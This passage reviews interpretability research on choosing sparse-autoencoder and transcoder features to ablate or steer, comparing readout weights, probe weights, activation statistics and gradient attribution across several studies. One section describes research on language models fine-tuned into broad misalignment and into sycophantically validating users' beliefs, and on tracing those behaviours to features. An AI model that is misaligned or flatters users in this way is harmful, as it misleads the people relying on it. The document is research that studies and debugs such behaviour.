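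A single transcoder feature cannot produce this shape from the injected vector alone. Its activation is a weighted sum of its inputs with a cut-off, so as the injection moves along a straight line, the activation can rise or fall but cannot do both. Something in between has to respond separately to each direction. With s for the injection strength, two intermediate features would be enough:

gate = max(0, b − p × max(0, s) − q × max(0, −s))

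Here b is the gate's activation without an injection, and p and q are positive numbers. One intermediate feature switches on when s is positive and the other when s is negative, and both lower the gate's activation.

Macar and colleagues searched for such intermediate features, which they call evidence carriers. A carrier's activation had to increase with injection strength and correlate with both detection and correct naming of the concept. Its output direction also had to have a negative dot product with a top gate's input direction, so that the carrier's activity lowers the gate's activation. This dot product is also a kind of readout weight, but it measures what a feature writes to the gate rather than to the vocabulary.

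Hundreds of thousands of features qualified. Some are specific to one concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to an injection of the concept "granite". Others, such as features for interjections and informal transitions, respond to many concepts.

To check that carriers suppress the gates, the researchers ablated the carriers and measured the top-ranked gate's activation for six concepts. At strength 4, ablating all the carriers roughly doubled the activation, from about 1,700–2,300 to about 3,800–5,950. Ablating only the top 5% also increased it substantially, while ablating features with weak attribution to the gate left it near its baseline. The pattern was the same for trees, which the model detects 97% of the time, and for monuments, which it never detects.

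The gate tends to stay more active for concepts that the model often misses. The researchers suggest that detection fails in these cases because the carriers don't suppress the gate enough. But the correlation between the top gate's activation and detection is only −0.228, so this one gate accounts for little of the variation between concepts.

Carriers also affect the model's answers, but their effect is much more diffuse than that of gates. Detection fell gradually from 38.6% to 13.8% as the researchers ablated 441,000 carriers, and patching all of them into runs without an injection raised detection to only about 10.5%. Like feature C in the earlier worked example, a carrier can affect the answer without any readout weight for "Yes", so ranking features by that weight would find carriers only by chance.

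Macar and colleagues then traced the effect with a method that does not rely on the direct path. For each feature they multiplied the rate at which its activation changes with injection strength by the rate at which the target output L changes with its activation, and added up the products as the strength rose from zero to s:

∫ (∂L / ∂a_i) × (∂a_i / ∂s) ds

If the output's sensitivity to the feature stayed constant, this score would equal that sensitivity times the total change in activation, which is the first-order estimate of what the ablation undoes. The score therefore includes the paths through later layers, and a feature that is always on at the same level scores zero. When "bread" was injected, the top-ranked gate was again prominent in the graph of high-scoring features, which is good evidence that its original rank was not an artifact of the direct attribution score.

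The two rates in the product selected only partly overlapping sets of features. A feature can respond strongly to the injection and still have little influence on the answer, for instance because later layers filter out what it writes. This could be happening to the exclamatory "Yes" features, though the ablation experiment doesn't show it.

### How far the null result reaches

The result is strong evidence against the common reasoning that the way to make a model say "Yes" less often is to remove whatever pushes it hardest towards "Yes". The effective edit here was to turn up features that promote "No".

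Readout weights can still help in choosing features despite this result, because direct logit attribution also found the gates. Both sets of 200 features came from the same ranking, separated only by the sign of their scores. A researcher who tested only the promoters of "Yes" would have found nothing and missed the powerful set of features at the other end. Interventions were needed to find out which end mattered, because the scores did not indicate it.

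Inactive features, like A in the worked example, can't explain the null result either, because the score includes activation. The experiment did not test selecting features by readout weight alone. That would probably do worse here, because many of the selected features would be inactive both with and without the injection, and ablating them would change nothing.

Another possibility is that the model's answer depends on features that promote "Yes", but on too many of them for a small set, such as these 200, to have much control over it. Ablating the top-ranked carriers also reduced detection only modestly, and a large reduction required ablating hundreds of thousands. Some of the carriers resemble the "Yes" features, and the same surprise interjections and informal transitions appear in both groups. If the evidence for "Yes" is spread over a vast number of features while a small number maintain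 the default "No", then removing 200 from the first group would have little effect and restoring 200 in the second would have a large one.

We could also have missed a small effect because of the outcome measure. Many concepts have detection rates close to 0% or above 90%, and for these the answer margin could shift noticeably without changing many replies. Even if we treat the 1,000 trials at each step as independent, a rate near 40% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The measure can register a large effect, as it did in the gate ablations, so ablating the "Yes" features did not have an effect of comparable size. We can't determine from the null result alone which of the remaining explanations is right.

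A confound in small open-source models also casts some doubt on what the task measures. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injecting concept vectors into these models raised the logit of "Yes" even for questions whose answer is plainly "No", such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. This general shift accounted for the whole increase on the question about injected thoughts.

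The zero rate of false positives in Gemma 3 27B does not rule out the same confound, because it was measured on trials without an injection. The gates tend to fire before "no" in everyday text, which would also fit a general shift. Macar and colleagues argue that their results are hard to reconcile with a generic bias towards "Yes", and the pairs of opposite vectors that both triggered detection do count against the simplest version of that bias. The comparison between the two lists still shows that the strongest promoters of "Yes" did not control the answer, whether the gates belong to a detector of tampering or to a general mechanism for answering "No".

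The null result comes from one model and one behaviour. The researchers chose Gemma 3 27B largely because transcoders for it were already public. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) object that a transcoder is a separately trained approximation, so its features may not match the computation inside the model. They also criticise using a language model as judge and selecting components by a cut-off on attribution scores.

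Their own experiments avoid all three. They inject a concept vector at one of ten token positions and ask the model to name the position or answer "none", then read the answer from the logits before the model writes anything. A general preference for "Yes" cannot produce a correct answer to this question. They test Qwen3-4B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, and use an optimisation procedure to find the 32 attention heads whose combined outputs most affect whether the model reports any position.

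In all three models, restoring these heads' outputs to their values from a run without an injection produced more "none" answers. Inserting their outputs from an injected run into a clean one produced more reports of a position. Zou and colleagues call these heads "gate heads".

Zou and colleagues' finding supports the general idea that some components control whether a model reports an injection, but their components are attention heads, not features. In Gemma 3 27B, Macar and colleagues found that ablating whole attention layers barely affected detection and that no single head was critical. The two studies used different tasks and models, which may explain the discrepancy. Zou and colleagues selected heads by measured effect, not by readout, so their experiments neither repeat nor contradict the null result for the "Yes" features.

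## Ablating features ranked by the weights of a truth probe

The Gemma 3 experiment ranked features by direct logit attribution, so it did not test a ranking that ignores activation. In September 2026, Tiwari and colleagues tested such a ranking, using a truth probe's weight vector in place of the unembedding vectors. Ablating the 16 features with the largest probe weights changed the model's answer on about 6% of statements, compared with about 18% when they chose the 16 features using activation as well.

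A feature with a large readout weight at least has a direct path to the answer through the vocabulary readout, but a feature can line up with a probe's vector w even if no later layer uses that direction. Both weights are dot products with a fixed vector, and both ignore activation. A ranking by probe weight can fail because it ignores activation, as the readout rule does, or because the model doesn't use what the probe detects, so its failure is weaker evidence against the readout rule than a direct test would be.

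### Information that a model holds but does not use

The distinction between what a probe can decode and what a model uses goes back to *Amnesic Probing*, by Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020). They studied BERT, an older language model that predicts words from the context on both sides. To remove a property such as part of speech, they trained a linear classifier to detect it and projected the classifier's direction out of the activations. They repeated this until a new classifier did no better than guessing the most common label, then measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

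A classifier could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Removing this information did not hurt word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. A classifier could decode coarse part of speech with 92% accuracy, and removing that information cut word prediction accuracy to 61.9%, while the random control left it at 89.7%. Across six properties, classifier accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal (0.085), though six properties are too few to show much.

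The result for phrases came from having BERT predict words it could see. When BERT had to fill in hidden words, as it did in training, removing the starts of phrases lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points and removing the ends lowered it by 1.5, slightly more than the random controls. The removal procedure can also do damage unrelated to the property it targets. For fine-grained parts of speech it deleted 585 directions, and deleting as many random ones was enough to cut word-prediction accuracy to 56%. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that two other removal methods work better.

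Huang and Chang (2025) report in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* that, in vision transformers that count objects, a component can also affect the output even when a probe can't decode the relevant information from it. A probe's failure to decode something from a component therefore doesn't show that the component is irrelevant.

Elazar and colleagues asked whether a model uses a property at all. Tiwari and colleagues started with a probe direction whose removal affects the model's answers, and asked which SAE features account for that effect.

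### The truth probe and the feature sets

Tiwari and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements about cities, inventors, chemical symbols and similar subjects, and instructed it to answer incorrectly. The model replied "True" or "False" to each. Half of the datasets consisted of negated versions of the statements. The truth probe, which Lennart Bürger and colleagues introduced in 2024, reads the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, here at layer 20. To fit it, Tiwari and colleagues regressed the activations on whether each statement was true and whether it was negated, and kept the part that tracked truth. The probe scored a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one 98% of the time.

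They rejected a logistic regression probe because its most heavily weighted features depended on how strongly they penalised large weights, even though it classified at least 98% of its training statements correctly whatever the penalty. The top 30 features under the strongest penalty and the top 30 under no penalty had only about four in common. This problem affects any ranking by probe weight, since two probes can work equally well and still have their largest weights on almost entirely different features.

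The SAE had 16,384 features. The rankings by probe weight and by the margin's gradient, neither of which includes activation, shared 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. By chance, they would share about 0.02 and 2.4. Across all features, the rank correlation between the two was 0.10.

These rankings produced three sets of 16 features: the highest by probe weight, the highest by gradient, and a "shared" set that ranked high in both. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, so filling the shared set meant going further down both lists.

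Another set came from a learned mask. Tiwari and colleagues gave every feature a weight m_i between 0 and 1 and adjusted these weights until

Σ m_i a_i (w · d_i)

came close to the probe's actual score on each statement, with a penalty that pushed most of the m_i towards zero. The product a_i (w · d_i) is the feature's contribution to the probe's score, much as direct logit attribution is its direct contribution to a logit. The mask therefore favours features that are both aligned with the probe and active on these prompts. Only 3 of its top 16 features were among the top 16 by probe weight.

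### Flipped answers and shifted readouts

The table gives averages over five seeds with 600 statements each. The readout shift is the relative change in the probe's own score.

| Ablated set (16 features each) | Answers flipped | Probe readout shift |
|---|---|---|
| Activation-aware mask | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Top 16 by probe weight | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Top 16 by gradient | 5.4% | 5.5% |
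| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

All outputs remained valid "True" or "False" answers. The standard deviation of the flip rates across seeds was at most one percentage point. The gradient ranking did poorly, perhaps because it leaves out activation, which is included in the versions of gradient attribution that have done well elsewhere.

Ablating features with large probe weights had a larger effect than ablating random ones, but most random features are inactive on any given prompt, so the comparison with the shared set is more informative. Ablating the shared set flipped twice as many answers as ablating the top 16 features by probe weight, even though the shared set made up only 5.7% of the residual stream's length and the top 16 made up 13.9%.

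Tiwari and colleagues attribute the weakness of the probe-weight ranking to its neglect of activation. The mask's success supports them, but neglect of activation can't be the whole explanation. Removing the 16 features took away 13.9% of the stream's length and shifted the probe's readout by 16%, which could not have happened if all of them had been nearly inactive, like feature A in the worked example. At least some were active, and the model made little use of what they added to the stream when it chose its answer. Both explanations may be partly right, because a few very active features could account for most of the removed length while the rest rarely fire.

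Tiwari and colleagues also describe the shift in the probe's readout as running opposite to the change in behaviour. That holds when comparing the shared set with the top 16 features by probe weight, but the mask changed both the readout and the behaviour the most. Some of the mask's larger effect may come from a larger edit, since they report the share of length removed only for the other two sets.

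The ordering held when they ranked features on half the statements and ablated them on the other half, though the gap was smaller. Ablating the shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers, and ablating the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 8.5%. Removing 54 shared features flipped 27% of answers and removing 96 flipped 31%, but removing all 126 flipped only 10%. The lowest-ranked features pushed the margin the other way and partly cancelled the effect of the rest.

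### The direction of the flips

Before the ablation, the model answered "True" to 710 of 800 statements. Ablating the 16 shared features turned 86 of those answers (about 12%) to "False" and 4 of the "False" answers (about 4%) to "True". The difference in counts is partly because the model had given far more "True" answers than "False" ones.

Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, which implies that about 74 of the 90 flips replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The prompt told the model to answer incorrectly, so on balance the ablation made it follow that instruction more often. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the shared features supply evidence for "True", so removing them pushes the answer towards "False" regardless of the facts.

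The effect also depended on the subject and on whether the statement was negated. In a sample balanced across the twelve datasets, the same ablation flipped 24% of answers to statements about Spanish–English translations and 13% of answers to their negated versions. It flipped no answers to statements about classes of animals, but 14% when those statements were negated. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that where nothing flipped, the margin was too large for such a small edit to reverse.

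### Removing the whole probe direction

Projecting the probe direction out of the residual stream flipped 18.1% of answers. On the same statements, ablating the shared set flipped 12.1%, and ablating the top 16 features by probe weight flipped 6.8%. Tiwari and colleagues infer that the shared features recover two-thirds of the direction's effect and that the features most aligned with the direction recover about one-third.

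The flip rates do have those proportions, but the features may not act through the probe direction. Ablating a feature removes all of d_i, including the parts at right angles to w. Ablating the shared set shifted the probe's readout by only 5%, while projecting out w removes the readout entirely. If the shared features worked mainly through w, ablating them should flip far fewer than two-thirds as many answers as projecting out w does. Much of their effect probably comes from directions that the probe doesn't read.

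The figure of 18.1% also doesn't measure how much the model relies on information about truth. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) removed a probe's direction from the activations of small sequence models, then trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case. Jiang explains this with an activation that stores the same value twice, h = (y, y). If the first probe reads the first copy, deleting that copy disables the probe, but a new one can read y from the second. The activation still contains y, but whether the model's performance suffers depends on which copy its later layers read.

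Jiang then kept removing directions until linear probes could no longer detect the information. This reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by less than 3%. Gemma may likewise represent truth in several directions. If so, removing only one would understate how much the model uses that information.

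### When the outcome is the probe's own prediction

Large probe weights matter more when the experimenter measures the probe's prediction instead of the model's answer. If a linear probe takes SAE activations as input, removing feature i changes the probe's score by −a_i w_i, where a_i is the feature's activation and w_i is its probe weight, and no later layer can cancel or redirect that change.

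In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) ran this kind of test on DINOv2, an image model, applied to video clips of people handling objects. They trained a linear probe to recognise 174 types of action from SAE features, then set the most heavily weighted features to zero without retraining the probe. Removing the top 50 reduced accuracy from 19.1% to 16.3%, while removing 50 random features left it at 19.2%. In an SAE variant trained to keep its features steady from frame to frame, removing just 10 features reduced accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%.

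Removing more features did not always reduce accuracy further. With 100 features removed, accuracy recovered to 17.4% in the standard SAE and 16.1% in the variant. Dokme and Vishwanath attribute such recoveries to interactions between features with positive and negative weights. The experiment tested only the probe's output, so it identifies features that the probe relies on but can't show which ones DINOv2 uses.

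If the SAE misses the information the probe uses, ablating SAE features may not change even the probe's prediction. Tiwari and colleagues had this problem when they tried their method on Qwen3-8B, with a probe for code that hard-codes the expected answers to pass its tests. The SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's margin. Ablating the features most aligned with the probe flipped about a third of its predictions on the reconstructed activations and almost none on the original ones. Tiwari and colleagues did not interpret these ablations as evidence about the model, so their findings about flipped answers come from Gemma alone.

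Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, measured how the same ablations affected a probe's score and the model's next token in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They used transcoder features to trace what contributed to each, then ablated the features that appeared in only one of the two traces. For a toxicity probe in Gemma, removing the features that contributed only to the probe cut its score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing any next tokens. Removing the features that contributed only to the next token changed that token every time but left the probe's score at 101.8.

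The separation was weaker for truthfulness in Gemma, where removing the probe's own features changed 25% of next tokens. In Llama, removing them changed no next tokens, but it hardly changed the truthfulness probe's score either, so that result shows little. The selection also favours a clean separation, because the first group excludes every feature that the tracing had linked to the next token. Palit and colleagues selected features by their traced contribution to the probe's score rather than by probe weight. Their toxicity result still shows that a probe can depend on features that have almost no influence on the model's next token.

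### Probe weights and SHAP values in GPT-2

In October 2026, Xie and Al-Moubayed's *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* trained a linear probe to classify film reviews as positive or negative from SAE features at layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, and used the probe to score the features. They then increased each of 116 features separately at the last token and recorded how the language model's own logit for "wonderful" changed relative to that for "awful".

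The size of a feature's probe weight barely predicted the size of its effect, with a rank correlation of 0.10. The signed weight predicted the signed effect better, with a correlation of 0.41, so probe weights gave some indication of the direction of a feature's effect.

Xie and Al-Moubayed were mainly interested in SHAP, a method from game theory for dividing a prediction among its inputs. For a linear probe, the SHAP value of feature i on one review is

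w_i (a_i − μ_i)

where μ_i is the feature's average activation in a reference sample. SHAP therefore adds activation to the probe weight, as the mask does. Averaged over 2,000 reviews, the size of the SHAP value predicted the size of the effect somewhat better than the probe weight did, with a correlation of 0.26. Part of this advantage may come from the design, since the researchers pushed each feature in proportion to its usual activation.

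The averaged SHAP value did not predict direction (−0.05), probably because its sign is largely a matter of chance. The average equals w_i times the difference between the feature's average activation on the 2,000 test reviews and on the 100 reference reviews. Both samples come from the same dataset, so this difference should be close to zero. Xie and Al-Moubayed found that SHAP values for individual reviews, which avoid this problem, predicted direction better.

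These correlations are fragile. When the researchers repeated the test on ten random draws of 20 features, none of the correlations remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The average correlations for probe weights still showed the same pattern, at 0.32 for direction and 0.14 for size. Samples of 20 features are too small to rule out a moderate relationship, and the draws overlap because they come from the same pool of 116.

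Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. They either added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence or deleted the only emotive word from a sentence. A good measure should pick out the features whose activations changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 for additions and 0.52 for deletions, while probe weights scored 0.61 and 0.50. They suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect.

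## Activation statistics and gradient attribution compared

The usual alternative to ranking features by readout or probe weights is to rank them by how closely their activations track a behaviour. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes one such rule, SDCV, which gives feature i the score

s_i = |mean of a_i on A − mean of a_i on B| / (variance of a_i on A + variance of a_i on B)

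where A and B are the two sets of examples. The score is high when a feature's activation separates the sets reliably. It also depends on scale: multiplying a feature's activations by ten divides its score by ten, so SDCV favours features that fire weakly but steadily.

In October 2026, Guo and colleagues examined what can be learned about an intervention from scores of this kind, and compared several of them with gradient attribution.

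### Why activations alone can't determine an effect

Write F(x) for a model's output, such as the log-probability of an answer, as a function of its activations x. Running the model on ordinary prompts gives a collection of activations and the outputs that go with them. Suppose there are only two prompts, with activations x_1 and x_2. Pick a direction v at right angles to x_1 − x_2, and define a second function

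F_t(x) = F(x) + t v · (x − x_1)

The added term is zero at x_1, and also at x_2 because v is orthogonal to the difference between them. F and F_t therefore give the same outputs on both prompts, and every correlation, difference in means or probe computed from those prompts is the same. But steering by εv changes F_t by εt more than it changes F. Since t can be any number, the observations are consistent with any effect of this edit, positive or negative.

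Guo and colleagues prove this for any number of prompts. Let V be the span of the differences between observed activations. If the average edit has any part outside V, the observed activations and outputs determine neither the size nor the sign of its effect. We can't learn from natural prompts how the output responds to changes in directions along which the activations never vary.

In their experiments, the median steering edit had more than 99.9% of its length outside V. This figure is so high mostly because the samples were small. They analysed prompts in groups of at most eleven, so V had at most ten dimensions, while the activation vector at each token had between 768 and 4,096. They caution that activations may vary in many more directions across a larger population of prompts.

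The proof also allows F to be almost any smooth function, whereas a trained model is one particular function. So activation statistics could still track effects well in real models, though the data they are computed from can't guarantee it.

This result does not apply to readout weights, because they come from the model's parameters, as gradients do, and not from a sample of activations and outputs. Readout weights can fail for a separate reason, which is that they leave out the paths through later layers. The result does apply to probe weights, because researchers fit them to observed activations.

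### Three sources of error in a probe's prediction

A correlation doesn't measure the size of an effect, so it must be converted before it can be compared with an intervention. Guo and colleagues fit a straight line that predicts the model's output from the projection of the final token's activation onto d_i. They multiply the line's slope by the change that the intervention makes in that projection, and call the product ρ the probe-implied change. This probe predicts the model's own output, unlike the truth probe in the previous section, which predicted whether a statement was true.

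Let α be the gradient estimate of the same intervention's effect, averaged over prompts. The gap between the two predictions splits exactly into three terms:

ρ − α = S + C − E

Each term has a small example in which the other two are zero.

S, the Stein residual, is the error from using the slope of a line fitted across prompts in place of the output's local slope. Suppose an activation is −1 or 1 equally often and the output is x³. The line through the two points has slope 1, but the curve has slope 3 at both points. If an edit adds 1 to the activation, the probe predicts that the output will rise by 1, while the gradient predicts a rise of 3.

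C is an omitted-variable term, which appears when the probe's weight on a feature includes the effect of something that varies with that feature. Suppose two activations are always equal and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first has slope 1, but changing the first alone doesn't change the output. This can happen when an SAE divides one concept among several features that fire together. It also happens when an ablation changes tokens that the probe doesn't read.

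E, the covariance between the edit and the gradient, matters for ablation because the size of the edit varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose an activation x is 0 or 2 equally often and the output is x²/4. Ablation subtracts 1 on average, and the fitted line has slope 1/2, so the probe predicts that the average output will fall by 1/2. The local slope is 0 when the activation is 0 and 1 when it is 2. Multiplying each edit by its local slope and averaging the results gives a predicted fall of 1.

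In this last example, ablation lowers the output by 0 or 1, an average of 1/2. The probe's prediction is exactly right, and the gradient's is twice the true effect. In the cubic example, adding 1 raises the output by an average of 4, so the gradient's prediction is closer. We can use the formula to see why the two predictions disagree, but we have to run the interventions to find out which is more accurate.

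### Predicting interventions in four models

Guo and colleagues compared activation statistics and gradient attribution in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the residual stream at one layer. The eleven tasks covered factual recall, word puzzles such as antonyms, patterns set up earlier in the prompt, and arithmetic. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and a separate 1,755 to measure effects. The outcome was the log-probability of the answer, in units of its standard deviation within each task.

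The first experiment steered with each of the ten features per task that had the largest probe slopes. At the median, the slope was about 130 to 400 times the actual effect, depending on the model, and it often had the wrong sign. The gradient had the right sign for all 380 combinations of feature and task, and its size was almost exactly right. This is nearly true by definition, since a gradient is the effect per unit of a very small push, and these pushes typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%.

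Larger pushes are a better test. When the push equalled the feature's highest activation on the evaluation prompts, the gradient still had the right sign for 93 to 98% of features, against 50 to 83% for the probe. At five times that strength, the gradient's estimate was off by more than half its own size for most of the features selected with FDFI. FDFI is a statistical method that scores how much each feature's activation helps to predict the output, after allowing for correlations between features.

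The gradient also became less reliable at identifying the single best feature for steering as the push grew. The test covered 28 combinations of model and task, and the best feature in each was the FDFI candidate with the strongest effect per unit of push. The gradient ranked that feature first in all 28 combinations for small pushes, in 16 at the highest natural activation, and in 5 at five times that activation. FDFI's own ranking put it first in between 2 and 4 combinations, and random choice would pick it in about 3.

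The probe and the gradient differed most on single-feature ablations. Among ablations that had any effect, the probe predicted the right sign in 17 to 35% of cases, compared with 91 to 97% for the gradient. The probe scored below the 50% expected by chance because it predicts no change whenever the feature is off at the final token, and that prediction counts as wrong.

Probes that average a feature's activity over the prompt almost eliminate that blind spot, but on the two Gemma models their predictions still had the opposite sign to the gradient's about half the time. Testing only a final-token probe therefore makes activation statistics look worse than they are, but averaging over the prompt isn't enough to make them match gradient attribution.

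The gradient was less consistent at predicting the size of an ablation's effect. The average correlation between its predictions and the measured effects was 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama, but only 0.60 and 0.57 in the two Gemma models.

### Selecting sets of features to ablate

Guo and colleagues used each of six rules to choose up to ten features per task, then ablated each set on prompts not used to choose it. The table shows the size of the average change in the answer's log-probability. The values for every rule except gradient attribution are calculated by subtracting the reported differences from the gradient attribution values.

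| Selection rule | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attribution | 0.47 | 0.51 | 2.17 | 0.31 |
| FDFI | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Difference in means | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Correlation | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Rank test | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Probe slope | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | below 0.01 |

Gradient attribution had a larger effect than correlation, the rank test and the probe slope in all 28 combinations of model and task. It beat the difference in means in 24 and FDFI in 23. Its average advantage over FDFI was not statistically reliable after accounting for variation between tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, FDFI did better. The difference in means, probably the most common rule in practice, matched gradient attribution in that model but fell well behind in the others.

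The design gives gradient attribution some advantage, because its sets are chosen to maximise the size of the summed predicted effect, which favours features that push the answer the same way. Correlation, the rank test, the difference in means and the probe slope rank features by absolute size, so their sets can include features whose effects cancel. Splitting each of those lists by sign before choosing features might narrow the gap.

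The experiment supports using gradients over activation statistics, but none of the six rules used readout weights, so it doesn't show where a ranking by readout weight would fall in the table.

A feature can be strongly associated with a task but have little effect on the answer, as Gemma-2-9B's completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak" shows. The model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that FDFI ranked first of 39 for this task moved the probability to 0.353. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though that edit was only a quarter as long. The gradient predicted both changes closely. The top-ranked feature was strongly active, but changes in the direction it wrote to hardly affected the answer.

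Guo and colleagues wrote the rule for choosing this example after seeing their overall results. The rule required gradient attribution to beat FDFI on the task, and only one task qualified. Neither ablation changed the model's top answer. On another prompt from the same task, about the language of Italy, gradient attribution wrongly predicted that ablating a set of ten gradient-selected features would make "Italian" more likely. The probability fell from 0.622 to 0.593.

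### Features behind misaligned answers

The tasks above have short, known answers, but people who want to edit features often care about broader behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI compared the two approaches in that setting. Their earlier method began by finding the features whose activations changed most during a harmful round of training. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) replaced that step with attribution because the features that change most need not cause the behaviour.

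They sampled pairs of completions from one model on the same prompt, one completion with the unwanted behaviour and one without. For each completion they took the loss, which is low when the model finds the completion probable, and its gradient g with respect to the activation vector x at each prompt token. A feature's attribution at that token is

−(g · d_i) ((x − x̄) · d_i)

where x̄ is the average activation vector over many prompts. This estimates how much the loss would rise if the activation's component along d_i returned to its average value. It uses that component in place of the SAE's own activation a_i. They averaged over the prompt's tokens and subtracted the score for the acceptable completion from the score for the unwanted one.

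Both completions follow the same prompt, so x is identical at the prompt's tokens and only the gradients differ. The result is in effect a gradient attribution for a margin between two whole completions, whereas a difference in activation would be exactly zero at these tokens.

One of the models had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly, and the other sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't. For each model, Dupre la Tour and Mossing took the top 100 features by attribution difference and the top 100 by difference in activation between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. They steered with one feature at a time, suppressing it in the misaligned model or amplifying it in the aligned one, then had a language model grade the new completions. In both cases, more of the features chosen by attribution changed the behaviour,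 and their average effect was larger.

The same feature ranked first by attribution for both behaviours. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature on either list did.

Some of gradient attribution's advantage may come from the choice of what to compare, not from the gradient. The attribution scores were based on comparing two completions of one model, while the activation scores were based on comparing two models, which can differ in many ways unrelated to the behaviour.

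A feature's unembedding tokens are those whose unembedding vectors lie closest in direction to the feature's output. Many of the top features by attribution also had revealing unembedding tokens. For the health model, these included "outrage" for the first feature, "murdering" for the second and "fraudulent" for the fourth. Steering with the first feature produced aggressive and incendiary text, which matched its label.

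This agreement counts in favour of readout labels, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing read the labels only of features they had already selected by attribution. Their SAEs typically have two million features, so many others could also have hostile top tokens, and the experiment doesn't show how many of those would change the model's behaviour. "Outrage" is also not an obvious word to search for when a model agrees with its users too readily.

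### Better sets than the statistical top k

Activation statistics also have a weakness that shows up even without comparing them with gradients. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (August 2026) tested four rules that rank features by how their activations relate to a behaviour. The rules used differences in mean activation, differences in how often a feature fires, a combination of both, and mutual information. They tested the rules on choosing between conflicting sources of knowledge, changing the sentiment of a text and making it less toxic.

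A higher score did not always mean a stronger steering effect. As the researchers increased the number of top-ranked features from 100 to 1,500, success rose at first, then levelled off or fell. They also kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with random picks from ranks 50 to 150. Over 32 draws, some sets steered Gemma-2-2B better than the original top 100.

The best of 32 random sets will often beat a fixed set by chance, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks. The levelling-off is stronger evidence, and so are some of the features the rules selected. For reducing toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, the top feature by difference in means was automatically described as relating to creativity in arts and design, and the third as relating to medical test results. Features for anger and vulgar language ranked fourth and fifth.

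Liu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to feature splitting, in which an SAE represents one broad concept with several similar features. One of these may have a high score while another with a comparable steering effect ranks much lower. Their remedy, neighbour-integrated selection, starts with the highest-scoring features and adds others whose decoder directions are close to them. The added features get less weight the further their directions are from those of the original features.

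This improved the average success rate in all 24 combinations of rule, task and model tested with Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B. The median gain was about 1.2 percentage points and the largest was 4.5. On the larger Gemma-3-12B, it helped in 11 of 12 combinations.

Similarity of direction is also an imperfect guide. The nearest neighbours of the feature for anger were features for profanity and negative emotion, with cosine similarities of about 0.2, but a feature about differing values in relationships had a neighbour about programming errors at 0.44. The gains show that activation scores miss useful features, but not that gradients would have found them, since the experiments included no gradient ranking.

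### Two gradient scores with different results

In Gemma-2-9B, feature sets selected by gradient attribution had far larger effects than those selected by any activation statistic. But in its instruction-tuned version, the gradient ranking by Tiwari and colleagues flipped only 5.4% of answers, slightly fewer than the ranking by probe weight. The most likely explanation is that the studies computed different scores, but this is an inference because neither study ran both scores on the same task.

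Guo and colleagues used the full ablation estimate, −a_i (d_i · g), summed over every token after the first. Tiwari and colleagues left out the activation a_i and ranked features by the average of |d_i · g| at the final token.

In the truth-probe study, the gradient ranking was almost unrelated to how active the features were, with a correlation of 0.07. Some of the 16 top-ranked features may therefore have had almost no activation to remove, like feature A in the earlier worked example.

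Taking the absolute value is also a problem, because a feature that raises the True–False margin on half the statements and lowers it on the rest scores as highly as one that always raises it.

Tiwari and colleagues suggest that features with large gradients may be nearly inactive or have the wrong sign. They also point out that a gradient is only a local approximation. That limitation seems less important for single features, since the gradient predicted the sign of 93% of single-feature ablations in Gemma-2-9B, but it may matter more for sets of 16 features.

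Dupre la Tour and Mossing distinguish a bare gradient, which finds features that could change an output if someone turned them up, from attribution, which finds features that contributed to the output on a given prompt. On that account, a bare gradient is suited to choosing features to steer, and attribution to choosing features to ablate.

*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) provides a partial check on steering, using a vision model. To change a target feature of the image's summary token, it selected image-patch features either by sensitivity alone or by sensitivity multiplied by activation. Selecting by sensitivity alone produced a larger response to small pushes, but the response levelled off sooner as the pushes grew. The activation-weighted choice became better at changing the target without disturbing other features as the number of features increased. The paper's explanation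 is that sensitivity alone selects features largely absent from the image. Including activation may therefore help with steering too, at least when the push is strong or involves many features.

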